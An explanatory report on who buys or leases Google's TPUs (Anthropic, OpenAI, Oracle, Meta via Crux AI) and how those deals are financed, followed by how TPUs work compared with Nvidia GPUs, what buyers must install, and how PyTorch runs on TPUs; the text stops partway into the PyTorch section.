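Reporters have announced several TPU "firsts", each about a different kind of deal. When Meta's talks with Google became public in November 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia-Google AI Chip Rivalry Escalates on Report of Meta Talks* (2025) noted that Google had already agreed to supply up to a million chips to Anthropic. "Supply" can mean renting, and Tom's Hardware later described the Anthropic deal as a Google Cloud agreement that would bring one gigawatt of capacity into use in 2026, so it was probably mostly a rental.

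In July 2026, DonanımHaber's Turkish article *Google, yapay zeka çiplerini ilk kez dış müşterilere açıyor* reported that Google was opening TPUs to independent cloud providers for the first time. On 27 October, five days after the Tom's Hardware article about Meta, Oracle announced that it would be the first hyperscaler other than Google to offer TPUs.

| Event | Date | Customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
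| Google Cloud starts renting TPUs to outsiders | 2018 | Google Cloud's customers |
| An AI developer agrees to use up to a million TPUs | October 2025 | Anthropic |
| Google delivers TPUs to customers' own data centers for the first time | April to June 2026 | Unnamed |
| Google makes public that Meta serves models on TPUs in production | October 2026 | Meta |
| Another hyperscaler announces that it will offer TPUs | October 2026, for 2027 | Oracle |

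Only the deliveries between April and June can support the claim of a first sale, and they came at least three months before the report about Meta.

### Who took the first delivery, and who sold it?

Google disclosed these deliveries on Alphabet's earnings call of 22 July. Ghoshal quoted finance chief Anat Ashkenazi as saying, "We delivered to customer data centers for the first time in Q2." She added that Alphabet had begun to record a small amount of revenue from TPU orders. On the same call, Sundar Pichai said Google would expand its sales according to demand, supply and its own need for chips to develop AI models. Google still kept most of its TPUs for its own work or to rent out.

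Ashkenazi's statement suggests that Google was the legal seller, because she described the deliveries as Google's own and said that Alphabet was recording revenue from the orders. Broadcom, a chip company that designs TPUs with Google, also provides them to a customer under its own contracts. If Broadcom had sold these first machines and only paid Google for the use of the design, Ashkenazi would have been less likely to describe the deliveries and revenue that way.

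It is harder to establish who received them. Ghoshal pointed out that the buyers might be large companies, governments or other cloud providers. Alphabet's written reports are unlikely to identify them. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's stock-market filing with everything its suppliers and investors had filed in 2026, and found that Alphabet did not name Anthropic anywhere, even though Anthropic owes Google Cloud more than $100 billion over the next seven years. Alphabet is even less likely to name a customer that bought a few racks of machines.

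The financial trading firms Pichai mentioned in April are plausible first buyers, and a few small orders would fit the small revenue. Anthropic is another candidate, because a data center dedicated to it opened in 2026. Meta is less likely, since every report of its talks about buying TPUs gave 2027 as the earliest date.

### How Anthropic gets its TPUs

Anthropic is by far the largest known outside customer. It rents TPUs from Google Cloud and will lease many more through Broadcom. Broadcom said in an April 2026 government filing that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through it, starting in 2027, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Anthropic called this its most significant computing commitment yet.

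The 3.5 gigawatts are in addition to the one gigawatt due in 2026 under the October 2025 agreement. The total of 4.5 gigawatts is 12 times the 375 megawatts that Meta was close to leasing from Crux AI in December. If each chip needs at least a kilowatt, that could power up to 4.5 million TPUs. However, Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's use of the new capacity depends on its continued commercial success, so it may not get all of it.

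A lease through Broadcom differs from renting in Google's cloud because Anthropic has to arrange the building separately. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Anthropic first commits to a data center, which takes a long time to build and connect to the grid. It chooses the chips later, leases them for five years, and has another company run the site. Anthropic's filing lists one such company, the neocloud Fluidstack, as a provider of data-center development and operations.

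Anthropic would therefore have exclusive use of the machines, and another company's staff would look after them. This is closer to having its own data center than to renting by the hour in Google's, but Anthropic would not be buying the machines and would not own the building.

Broadcom also lends Anthropic some of the rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a quarterly fee under an equipment lease. Instead of paying cash, Anthropic can give Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes normally carry 9 percent annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way, it would owe about $1.09 billion after one year and $1.56 billion after five.

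A separate company, rather than Google or Broadcom, may own some of the chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported deal of about $36 billion, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, in which a special-purpose vehicle would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. A special-purpose vehicle is a company that investors set up to hold particular assets and the debts that paid for them. Forkast puts the debt of such vehicles at $71 billion. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses on about $30 billion of it if the chips are worth less than expected.

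These reports are less well supported than Anthropic's own filing, and Augment had no confirmation that the $36 billion deal had closed. The chips the vehicles would own may be the same ones Anthropic leases through Broadcom, so adding the vehicles' debts to Anthropic's lease payments could count the same hardware twice.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

The best figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission so that it could sell shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced the filing on 26 October. The form has to describe the company's large contracts because they affect what its shares are worth.

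Parekh picks out three items connected with TPUs and adds them up to roughly $400 billion or more:

| Item | Amount | Period | Is it all for TPUs? | Is it a firm commitment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leases through Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Five years per lease | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum spending with Google Cloud | $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Unknown | Yes |
| Further computing power from Google and other providers | $125 billion to $150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | Yes | No, an estimate |
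| **Total** | **$401 billion to $426 billion** | | | |

The sum is correct, but it combines three kinds of figures. Only the $161.2 billion, about 40 percent of the total, is both a firm commitment and entirely for TPUs.

Anthropic does not break down **the Google Cloud money** by chip. Google Cloud also rents out Nvidia's GPUs and sells storage, networking and other services, any of which Anthropic might use. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and in the filing it describes them as a single pool, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). TPUs probably account for most of the money, since they are the main thing Anthropic has announced it is getting from Google Cloud, but the share could be well below 100 percent.

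This part of the total has also grown. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, raised the minimum to about $121.3 billion. If the Broadcom leases have not changed, the total is now $407.5 billion to $432.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found the same minimum in another amended version filed on 10 November.

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) explains that Anthropic must pay the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. If Anthropic spent only $100 billion with Google Cloud by July 2033, it would have to pay the remaining $21.3 billion. Google must build and deliver the capacity before it receives most of the money.

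Sean calculates that the minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year. That would rent about 350,000 Ironwood chips around the clock at Google's public price for a three-year commitment. Anthropic's October 2025 agreement was for up to a million TPUs, so Anthropic either gets a large discount, expects to spend well above the minimum, or gets some of the chips another way.

Anthropic estimates that further TPU capacity would cost $125 billion to $150 billion, and it leaves this amount out of the filing's table of obligations. The estimate could change a great deal before 2028, because it depends on how fast Anthropic grows and what the next generations of chips cost. Google would not necessarily receive all of the money, since other companies may provide some of the capacity.

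Leaving the estimate out also makes TPUs look like a smaller part of Anthropic's plans. Parekh's $400 billion is about half of the nearly $800 billion in total commitments he compares it with. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended filing lists about $895.4 billion in signed purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing. The Broadcom leases and the Google Cloud minimum total $282.5 billion, a little under a third of that.

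Forlini (2026) uses a much lower total in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Global Data Center Hub explains that the filing contains several overlapping measures, such as purchase commitments, leases that have not started, and contracts signed after June. Press totals differ because they include different measures, so comparing individual contracts is safer than comparing totals.

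Anthropic can afford the early payments. In the 12 months after September, $69.8 billion of its commitments is due, and it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Sean. Its revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, which over a full year would roughly equal those 12 months of payments. The later payments depend on much more growth.

That growth has to come largely from models Anthropic has not yet built. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Less than a third of that went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on research and development. If new models stopped attracting customers, Anthropic could cut this research, but it would still owe the minimum payments.

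Anthropic is also only partly an "outside" customer. Google is one of its investors, though its shares carry no vote and it can hold at most 14.99 percent of the company, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Some of the money Anthropic pays for TPUs may therefore have come from Google.

### OpenAI's plan to buy

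The Information reported in late October that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs, having only rented them before. Parekh, who relays the report, says the financial terms are unknown. He also says OpenAI was advertising for an engineer to lead the adaptation of its most advanced models to TPUs, for both training and inference. The job suggests that OpenAI planned more than a brief trial, but also that much of the work remained to be done.

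OpenAI has backed away from TPUs before. Parekh writes that after its rental of TPUs from Google Cloud became known in 2025, OpenAI signed a new deal with Nvidia and said it had no current plans to use TPUs. It has since made very large commitments to Nvidia and is developing its own chip with Broadcom. Its plan to buy TPUs is therefore more tentative than Anthropic's contracts. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici of SemiAnalysis listed OpenAI as a TPU customer on 5 November, but they may have meant rented chips.

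It is also unclear where OpenAI would put the TPUs. It relies heavily on other companies' data centers, including Oracle's. If it bought TPUs and installed them in one of those data centers, it would own the chips without running the building.

### Oracle's plan to rent out TPUs

On 27 October, Oracle and Google announced that TPUs would be available through Oracle's large cloud business, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (Oracle, 2026). EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026) reports that the service should start in 2027 and grow over several years, and that the companies had not disclosed its capacity or prices.

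Accounts of the announcement disagree about which chips Oracle will offer. Parekh writes that customers will get both eighth-generation chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. EconoTimes reports that the companies had not disclosed the models. A short Chinese report, 钛媒体's *甲骨文将于2027年在云平台提供谷歌TPU*, mentions both chips, but only to explain what the eighth generation consists of. The two chips are the obvious choice for a service starting in 2027, but Oracle may not have promised both.

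Unlike most of Google's earlier customers, Oracle is buying the chips, according to The Information's report as relayed by Parekh. Oracle will then rent them to large customers it shares with Google, and will lose money if the chips sit idle.

Oracle will also have to fit the machines into its own data centers. It will connect the TPUs to one another with Google's copper and optical links, according to CBINEWS's *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (2026). Its own network, Acceleron, will connect them to customers' existing databases and storage. This may be the main attraction for companies that keep their data with Oracle, because they could use TPUs without moving the data to Google Cloud.

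Neither company has named the customers. Parekh hints that OpenAI may be one, since Oracle is one of OpenAI's main data center suppliers. If he is right, OpenAI's plan and Oracle's purchase might involve some of the same chips, so counting them separately could overstate Google's sales.

### Neoclouds and how Crux AI works

TPUs were already running outside Google's data centers before Oracle's announcement. Parekh names Fluidstack as an example of a neocloud that runs them in its own data centers. Fluidstack's role can vary by deal. Anthropic's filing describes it as a company that develops and operates data centers, which does not require it to own the chips inside them.

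Crux AI, the joint venture of Blackstone and Google, rents out nothing but TPUs. Its business works as follows:

1. Blackstone's funds put in their initial $5 billion. This money is equity, so Blackstone earns a profit only after Crux has paid its lenders, and is among the first to lose if the business does badly.
2. Crux borrows much more from banks. It has asked to raise its loans from $22 billion to $29 billion so that it can buy more chips, according to IT之家's *消息称Meta接近达成数百亿美元协议，拟从Crux AI租赁谷歌TPU* (2026).
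3. Crux buys TPUs from Google.
4. Crux installs the TPUs in data centers and aims to have 500 megawatts to rent out by 2027.
5. Customers lease the capacity for several years. Crux uses their rent to run the data centers and repay the banks, and its owners share what is left.

With the larger loan, Crux would have $34 billion, 85 percent of it from the banks. Borrowing this much raises the owners' return if all goes well, because they earn the profit on $34 billion of equipment after investing only $5 billion. But if the equipment and contracts turned out to be worth 15 percent less than Crux had paid, the loss would wipe out the owners' equity.

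The loan also determines how much rent Crux needs. If it paid 7 percent interest (the actual rate is unknown) and repaid the $29 billion in equal installments over five years, it would owe the banks about $7.1 billion a year. With all 500 megawatts rented out, each megawatt would have to bring in about $14 million a year to cover the loan, before electricity and staff. A 375-megawatt customer such as Meta would have to pay at least $26 billion over five years, which fits reports that its lease would be worth tens of billions of dollars.

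The rent could be lower if the loan also pays for later expansion. At the $26 million per megawatt implied by Morgan Stanley's estimate, Crux could fill 500 megawatts for $13 billion, less than half of what it wants to borrow.

Crux also depends heavily on one customer, because Meta would take 375 of the first 500 megawatts. A signed lease from a company as large as Meta would make it much easier for Crux to borrow the extra $7 billion, and the banks may be waiting for one. If the talks failed, Crux would have to find other tenants for Meta's share in the same year that Oracle started offering TPUs too.

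## How does a TPU work, and how does it differ from an Nvidia GPU?

Most of a TPU's speed comes from a few large grids of circuits that only multiply numbers and add the results. A GPU does the same arithmetic in many smaller units spread across its programmable cores. Both chips can run large language models. They differ more in how data reaches the arithmetic circuits, how thousands of chips work together, and what a company must install before turning them on.

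### Why the work is mostly multiplication

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. A neuron with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 5 and 7 gets 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. A second neuron with the same inputs but weights 6 and 8 gets 22.

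A matrix is a table of numbers in rows and columns. If each row of one matrix holds the inputs for one request, and each column of another holds the weights of one neuron, then multiplying the two matrices gives every neuron's sum for every request:

```
1 2     5 6     19 22
3 4  ×  7 8  =  43 50
```

This takes eight multiplications. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons needs 100 million multiplications for each request but applies the simple function only 10,000 times. So a chip that multiplies matrices quickly can speed up almost the whole network.

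### A grid through which numbers flow

A processor that handles multiplications one by one has to read the numbers from memory and write the result back each time. Reading a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than the arithmetic does, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). The first TPU, which the paper describes, avoids most of this reading by using a systolic array, a grid named after the contraction of the heart because data moves through it in regular pulses.

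Each cell of the array holds one weight. In every cycle, it multiplies the input arriving from its left by that weight and adds the product to the running total arriving from above. It then passes the input to the right and the new total down.

For the example above, a 2 by 2 array holds the weights 5 and 6 in its top row and 7 and 8 in its bottom row. The first number of each request enters the top row, and the second number enters the bottom row one cycle later.

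| Cycle | Top left (weight 5) | Top right (weight 6) | Bottom left (weight 7) | Bottom right (weight 8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = **19** | idle |
| 3 | idle | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = **43** | 6 + 2×8 = **22** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 18 + 4×8 = **50** |

The numbers in bold leave the bottom of the array as finished results. The one-cycle delay brings the input 2 to the bottom left cell at the same time as the total 5 from above. The intermediate totals (5, 15, 6 and 18) never go to memory.

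The cells are idle half the time in this example because there are only two requests. With 100 requests, the array would need 102 cycles and each cell would be busy for 98 percent of them. A larger array also uses each input more times after reading it. An array 256 cells wide uses each input in 256 cells, compared with two here.

The first TPU, from 2015, had an array of 256 × 256 = 65,536 cells, each of which did two operations per cycle, a multiplication and an addition. At 700 million cycles a second, the chip had a peak of about 92 trillion operations a second on eight-bit whole numbers. An Ironwood chip has a peak of 4,614 trillion on eight-bit numbers, about 50 times as many.

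A chip reaches its peak only if every cell does useful work in every cycle. Jouppi and colleagues measured an average of 21 trillion operations a second across six of Google's applications, less than a quarter of the peak. A bigger array would have made this slightly worse. One application used a 600 by 600 matrix of weights, which the array processed in nine pieces, taking 18 microseconds. A 512 by 512 array would have needed only four pieces, but each would have taken four times as long, even with much of the array empty, raising the total to 32 microseconds. The TPU v4, which Google began using in 2020, has eight smaller arrays, each 128 by 128.

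### Why fetching data often limits inference

The main reason for the low average was memory. To keep all its cells busy, the first TPU had to use each weight about 1,350 times after fetching it. The usual way to reuse a weight is to process requests in batches. One application that Jouppi and colleagues tested ran in batches of 200 and reached only 13 percent of peak speed. A larger batch would have been more efficient, but the application's developers required an answer within 7 milliseconds, and a batch of 250 took 10 milliseconds.

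Today's accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. An Ironwood chip has eight stacks, which hold 192 gigabytes (GB) in total, and it can read 7,380 GB a second, according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. This is over 200 times the memory bandwidth of the first TPU, but arithmetic has also become much faster.

If a model with 100 billion one-byte weights runs on a single Ironwood chip, the chip must read all 100 gigabytes to generate one token for one user, which takes about 13.6 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes about 0.04 milliseconds at peak speed, so the arrays would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. With 300 users in a batch, the chip still reads the weights only once per step, but the arithmetic takes about 13 milliseconds, so both the memory and the arrays are busy.

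Batching cannot spread every memory read across users. The chip also has to read the stored intermediate results for each user's conversation, called the KV cache. No two users share all of their cache, and it grows with the length of the text, so long conversations can leave the arrays idle even when there are many users.

Dividing the model among several chips also saves time. Ten chips can each read a tenth of the weights in about 1.4 milliseconds. But they must combine their results at every layer, so the links between them have to be fast.

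### How Google links thousands of chips

TPU v4, Ironwood and TPU 8t chips are connected in a three-dimensional grid, where each chip has direct links to six neighbors. Links also connect opposite edges of the grid, making it a three-dimensional torus. The chips can read and write each other's memory over these links without going through the host computers.

An Ironwood rack holds 64 chips, linked as a cube of 4 by 4 by 4. Inside the cube, 64 links run along circuit boards and 80 through copper cables, according to *TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija, 2025), a talk by the Google engineer who leads the work on these racks. Another 96 links leave the cube through optical fibers, 16 from each face. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports that optical links can cover longer distances than electrical ones but cost more than ten times as much.

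The fibers lead to optical circuit switches, where tiny mirrors reflect light from one fiber into another. By tilting the mirrors, Google can within milliseconds change which racks are directly connected, without moving any cables. The TPU v4 used 48 switches to join 64 racks into a machine of 4,096 chips. It needed 48 because the 96 fibers from each rack form 48 pairs from opposite faces of a cube, and both fibers in a pair have to meet at the same switch.

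The switches are most useful when something breaks. Suppose that each host computer works 99 percent of the time and that a training job needs 1,024 chips, which have 256 hosts. If the cables were fixed and the job had to run on 16 particular racks, all 256 hosts would be working only about 8 percent of the time. With the switches, the job can use any 16 fully working racks. On average, about 54 of the machine's 64 racks would be fully working, enough for three such jobs at once. Jouppi and colleagues also find that three-quarters of the machine would be doing useful work. They put the cost of the switches, fibers and other optical parts at less than 5 percent of the machine's total.

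A training job can also extend beyond one pod. Google's new Virgo network can connect more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one data center, though data moves more slowly over it than over the direct links inside a pod.

### What an Nvidia GPU does differently

An Nvidia data-center GPU has more than a hundred programmable cores. Each core keeps many small streams of work ready, so that it can switch to another when one has to wait for memory. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* contrasts this with the systolic array and says that a GPU must access its registers or shared memory for every calculation. That is a fair description of the general-purpose circuits in a GPU, but it leaves out the part that does most of the work in AI. Since 2017, Nvidia has built matrix units, called Tensor Cores, into its GPUs, and these also reuse each number they read. (Google uses nearly the same name, TensorCore,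 for a much larger block. An Ironwood chip has two.)

TPUs and GPUs both have matrix units and control hardware, but in different proportions. A TPU has a few big matrix units and a compiler that schedules data movement in advance, while a GPU has hundreds of small matrix units and more hardware for scheduling work while a program runs. Control circuits took up only 2 percent of the first TPU chip. The GPU's extra control hardware uses space and power, but it helps the GPU handle programs that are irregular or not carefully tuned.

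Nvidia's racks differ more clearly from Google's. An NVL72 rack contains 72 GPUs, and any of them can reach any other through a single switch. Customers build larger clusters by joining racks with a slower network. Google's Ironwood pod connects 9,216 chips with direct links, 128 times as many chips as an NVL72 has.

That ratio overstates the TPU's advantage, because data often has to pass through other chips. If an Ironwood pod forms a grid of 16 by 24 by 24, chips can be up to 8 + 12 + 12 = 32 links apart. This distance matters more when every chip may need to reach every other than when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbors, as they can in much of training. For inference, 72 GPUs are often enough, because 72 of Nvidia's newest, the R200, have about 20 terabytes of memory in total, which can hold a model with trillions of weights.

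A single Nvidia GPU has much better specifications than a single TPU. Nvidia's R200 peaks at 35 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) when training with four-bit numbers, against 12.6 for the TPU 8t, according to Tom's Hardware. It also reads its memory at 22 terabytes a second, about three times as fast as Google's new chips, partly because it has a newer kind of HBM. Google can make up for this by using more chips, which is no disadvantage if three TPUs cost less than one GPU to buy and run.

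### The current TPUs

Google announced the TPU 8t and 8i in April 2026, and the 8tx and 8i Max on 9 November. The 8tx is a TPU 8t with a different host computer and network, and the 8i Max puts two TPU 8i chips into one package.

| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | TPU 8tx | TPU 8i Max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main use | Training and inference | Large-scale training | Inference | Confidential inference, small-scale training | Inference with very long texts |
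| HBM | 192 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB | 216 GB | Not published |
| HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | 7,380 | 6,528 | 8,601 | Not published | About 17,200 |
| On-chip memory | 128 MB | 128 MB | 384 MB | Not published | 768 MB |
| Peak speed (petaflops) | 4.6 (eight-bit) | 12.6 (four-bit) | 10.1 (four-bit) | 12.6 (four-bit) | About 20.2 (four-bit) |
| Most chips on direct links | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1,152 | Not published | Not published |

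The 8t and 8i figures come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), a technical description by an engineer and a product manager at Google. The 8i Max figures are double the 8i's, as calculated in Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. The 8tx figures come from TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, which took them from INSIDE, a Taiwanese outlet.

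The peak speeds are not directly comparable, because Ironwood's is for eight-bit numbers and the others are for four-bit numbers, which take less memory and computation but can represent far fewer values. Gupta and Mugazambi write that four-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of the 8t's matrix units. At eight bits, the 8t should therefore reach about 6.3 petaflops, only 37 percent more than Ironwood.

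The same problem affects Google's statement that an 8t pod has nearly three times the computing performance of an Ironwood pod. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat gives the new pod 121 exaflops (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops), compared with 42.5 for Ironwood. At equal precision, the new pod would have about 1.4 times Ironwood's performance. Four-bit numbers are an advantage where they are accurate enough, but some parts of training need more precision.

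Tom's Hardware concludes from the 8i Max that Google is closing the gap in computing speed with Nvidia, whose R200 reaches 50 petaflops in inference. This is true per package, because each 8i Max package contains two chips that are counted as one. The main practical benefit of the 8i Max is density, since Google says twice as many chips now fit in the same rack.

### Why training and inference now get different chips

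Training processes huge batches, so the chip uses each weight many times after fetching it, and arithmetic is more often the limit. In inference, the limit is often memory. The 8i therefore has 32 percent more memory bandwidth than the 8t but 20 percent less peak speed. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the inference chip Google showed at the conference has eight stacks of HBM, while the training chip has six.

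The 8i also has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, three times as much as Ironwood, so more of the KV cache can stay on the chip. Vahdat writes that this keeps a model's "active working set entirely on-chip". For a large model, that can be true only when many chips share the work, because each chip's on-chip memory is about a thousandth the size of its HBM.

The links differ too, mainly because of mixture-of-experts models. In these, parts of each layer consist of many separate "experts", and each token goes to only a few of them. The experts are on different chips, so any chip may have to send data to any other. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the longest route is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 links. For the 8i, Google replaced the torus with a layout called Boardfly:

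1. Four chips form a ring on a circuit board.
2. Eight boards form a group, in which every board has a direct link to every other.
3. Optical switches connect up to 36 groups directly to one another.

No route in a Boardfly pod is longer than seven links. Gupta and Mugazambi say this can cut delays by up to half in work that involves a lot of communication. The full layout has 1,152 chips (36 × 8 × 4). Up to 1,024 are active at a time, so the rest are presumably spares.

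In the 8i, Google replaced the SparseCores found in Ironwood and the 8t with a circuit that quickly combines results from many cores. SparseCores speed up lookups in very large tables, and recommendation models depend heavily on these lookups. Jouppi and colleagues found that the TPU v4's SparseCores made such models five to seven times faster while using only 5 percent of the chip's area. The 8i may therefore be a poor choice for the models that rank posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram, even if it suits Meta's language models well.

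The training chip and the inference chip can each do the other's work, but less efficiently. Google used to roughly alternate between the two kinds, and Vahdat says it decided to make both at once after predicting several years ago that demand for inference would grow. The split makes more sense for Google than for a small buyer. Google can move jobs around a large fleet when the balance between training and inference changes, but a company that has bought only one kind of chip cannot.

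### Why the TPU 8tx has AMD processors

A host computer prepares data for the TPUs and sends them instructions. In the 8t and 8i, the host uses Google's own Axion CPU. The 8tx uses an AMD EPYC processor instead, because of a security feature called confidential computing.

Encryption normally protects data while a computer stores or sends it, but the computer has to decrypt the data to work on it. Someone who controls the machine could then read it. In the 8tx, prompts and model weights stay encrypted in the host's memory. The host checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it access, and sends it the data encrypted. While the TPU works on the data, its hardware isolates the job from everything else on the machine.

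This protection is especially useful when TPUs are outside Google's buildings. An AI developer that leases chips from a company like Crux AI has to put its model's weights, perhaps its most valuable property, on machines that another company's staff can touch. TechRadar reports that Google plans to let some customers install the 8tx in their own data centers. But Google and AMD have not published some important security details, so outsiders cannot yet judge how good the protection is.

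Google has not explained why it did not use Axion. TechRadar suggests that Google's tested security system so far works only with AMD and Intel processors. All the machines on Google Cloud's list for confidential computing use one or the other, and Google's security experts had already examined AMD's firmware in depth. Building the same protection around Axion would have taken longer and given customers a system with no track record. AMD says another benefit is that its processors run software written for x86, the instruction set that most servers use (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). That would be convenient for companies with older software, but security is the more convincing reason, since Google used Axion in the 8t and 8i.

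### What a specialized chip gives up

According to Google Cloud, a TPU cannot run a word processor or process bank transactions, but this matters little because the host's CPU can. The TPU's limitations in AI work matter more.

A program that spends most of its time on operations other than matrix multiplication, such as adding or rearranging numbers, leaves the matrix units mostly idle, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud TPU*. Matrices that don't fit the units evenly also waste capacity. A 130 by 130 matrix is slightly too big for a 128 by 128 array, so the chip has to process it in four pieces, three of them nearly empty, and only about a quarter of the cells' work is useful. Programmers who know about this can often avoid it by choosing better sizes. GPUs have the same problem on a smaller scale because their matrix units are smaller.

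A bigger risk is that researchers will invent a kind of model that uses much less matrix multiplication. That would be a serious problem for TPUs and a smaller one for GPUs. So far, TPUs have worked well as model designs have changed. In July 2016, recurrent networks, an older design for handling text and speech, made up 29 percent of the work on Google's first TPUs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist yet. By October 2022, transformers accounted for 57 percent of training on the TPU v4 and recurrent networks for 2 percent. Both designs consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so Google could keep the systolic array and change the memory and links around it.

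### What a buyer has to install

Google does not seem to have published its requirements for TPUs in other companies' buildings, so the best guide is how it installs them in its own. A full Ironwood pod fills 144 racks, plus separate racks for the optical switches and coolant pumps. According to XPU.pub, Google has said that such a pod needs nearly 10 megawatts, or roughly 70 kilowatts per rack.

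**The racks** are wider than usual, so they may not fit the rows of an existing data center. Each takes 416-volt alternating current and contains its own backup battery. The building's power supply must also handle sudden swings in demand, which Makhija lists among the main challenges. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then wait for one another's results, so their power use rises and falls together. Ironwood racks have a control system that can limit their power use within 15 milliseconds.

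**Cooling** probably takes the most preparation. Water or another liquid flows through copper plates on top of the chips and carries the heat to a separate cabinet, where the heat passes into the building's own water supply. According to Padilla and Iyengar (2025), in *Evolution of Google’s IT Liquid Cooling*, the owner first installs pipes, power and sensors, then puts in the cooling cabinets, tests them for leaks and fills them before any computers go in. Afterwards, staff have to watch for leaks, corrosion and microbes growing in the water, and some of the tools for this are not sold ready-made. Google had about a gigawatt of liquid-cooled equipment by 2024, and Padilla and Iyengar say it has been working 99.999 percent of the time since 2020. Few buyers have that much experience, and the talk lists data centers owned by other companies as one of the remaining challenges.

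A building without water pipes for cooling could instead use Brazos, a unit Google announced in June 2026 that cools chips with liquid and then blows the heat into the room's air (Padilla and Iyengar (2026), *Introducing Brazos*). It can handle about 60 kilowatts per rack and fits a standard rack design. The announcement does not mention TPUs, and a full Ironwood rack seems too hot and too wide for Brazos, so a buyer would probably need a version with fewer chips in each rack.

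Chips in different racks need fibers and optical switches to work as one machine, and the host computers need an ordinary network to reach storage and users. Since the TPU v4, a buyer has been able to start using each rack as soon as its own chips and cables are ready, whereas a TPU v3 system could not run until Google had installed and tested all 1,024 chips.

These requirements change with each generation. An 8t pod has 9,600 chips in 300 racks. Each rack holds 32 chips, half as many as an Ironwood rack, and Google now cools the optical parts with liquid as well. A company that prepares a building for Ironwood may therefore have to rearrange it for its next purchase. The same is true of Nvidia's racks, which also need liquid cooling and have changed quickly. Oracle already runs many Nvidia racks, so it has much of the necessary experience, though not with Google's racks or optical switches.

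A buyer with modest needs can avoid much of this by building less than a full pod. Jouppi and colleagues report that on one day in November 2022, 43 percent of the slices in use on Google's TPU v4 machines had 64 chips or fewer, few enough to fit in a single rack. A trading firm might manage with a few racks and a few hundred kilowatts.

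## How does Meta's PyTorch software run on a TPU?

A PyTorch program consists of operations, such as multiplying two matrices, and can run on any chip that has software to perform them. Nvidia's GPUs have had such software since PyTorch's early days. TorchTPU, which Google and Meta released in October 2026, provides it for TPUs. Running most PyTorch programs on a TPU now takes very little effort, but getting a large model to run fast can still take specialists weeks.

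### Why PyTorch and TPUs were a poor match

Meta's AI researchers started developing PyTorch in 2016 and released it in 2017, according to 智东西. Google built the TPU's software around TensorFlow and JAX.

PyTorch is hard to run on TPUs partly because the two are designed for different ways of executing a program. PyTorch normally carries out each operation as soon as the program reaches it, which is called eager execution. Programmers like it because they can stop anywhere, look at an intermediate result and see which line went wrong. TPUs rely on Google's compiler, XLA, which turns a long sequence of operations, called a graph, into instructions before any of the operations run. The more of the program XLA can work on at once, the better it can keep the chip's matrix units supplied with data.

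Meta's Jana van Greunen said the company has to run language models, advertising and recommendation systems on several kinds of hardware. If Meta had rewritten its models in JAX and kept the PyTorch versions, someone would have to update one version every time researchers changed the other.

Google's first bridge between the two, PyTorch/XLA, came out in 2020. It let people write in PyTorch but put off the calculations, as in this simplified version of an example from PyTorch's developer forum:

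```
b = torch.cos(a)    # recorded, not calculated
c = torch.sin(b)    # recorded, not calculated
print(c)            # XLA compiles both steps, and the TPU runs them
```

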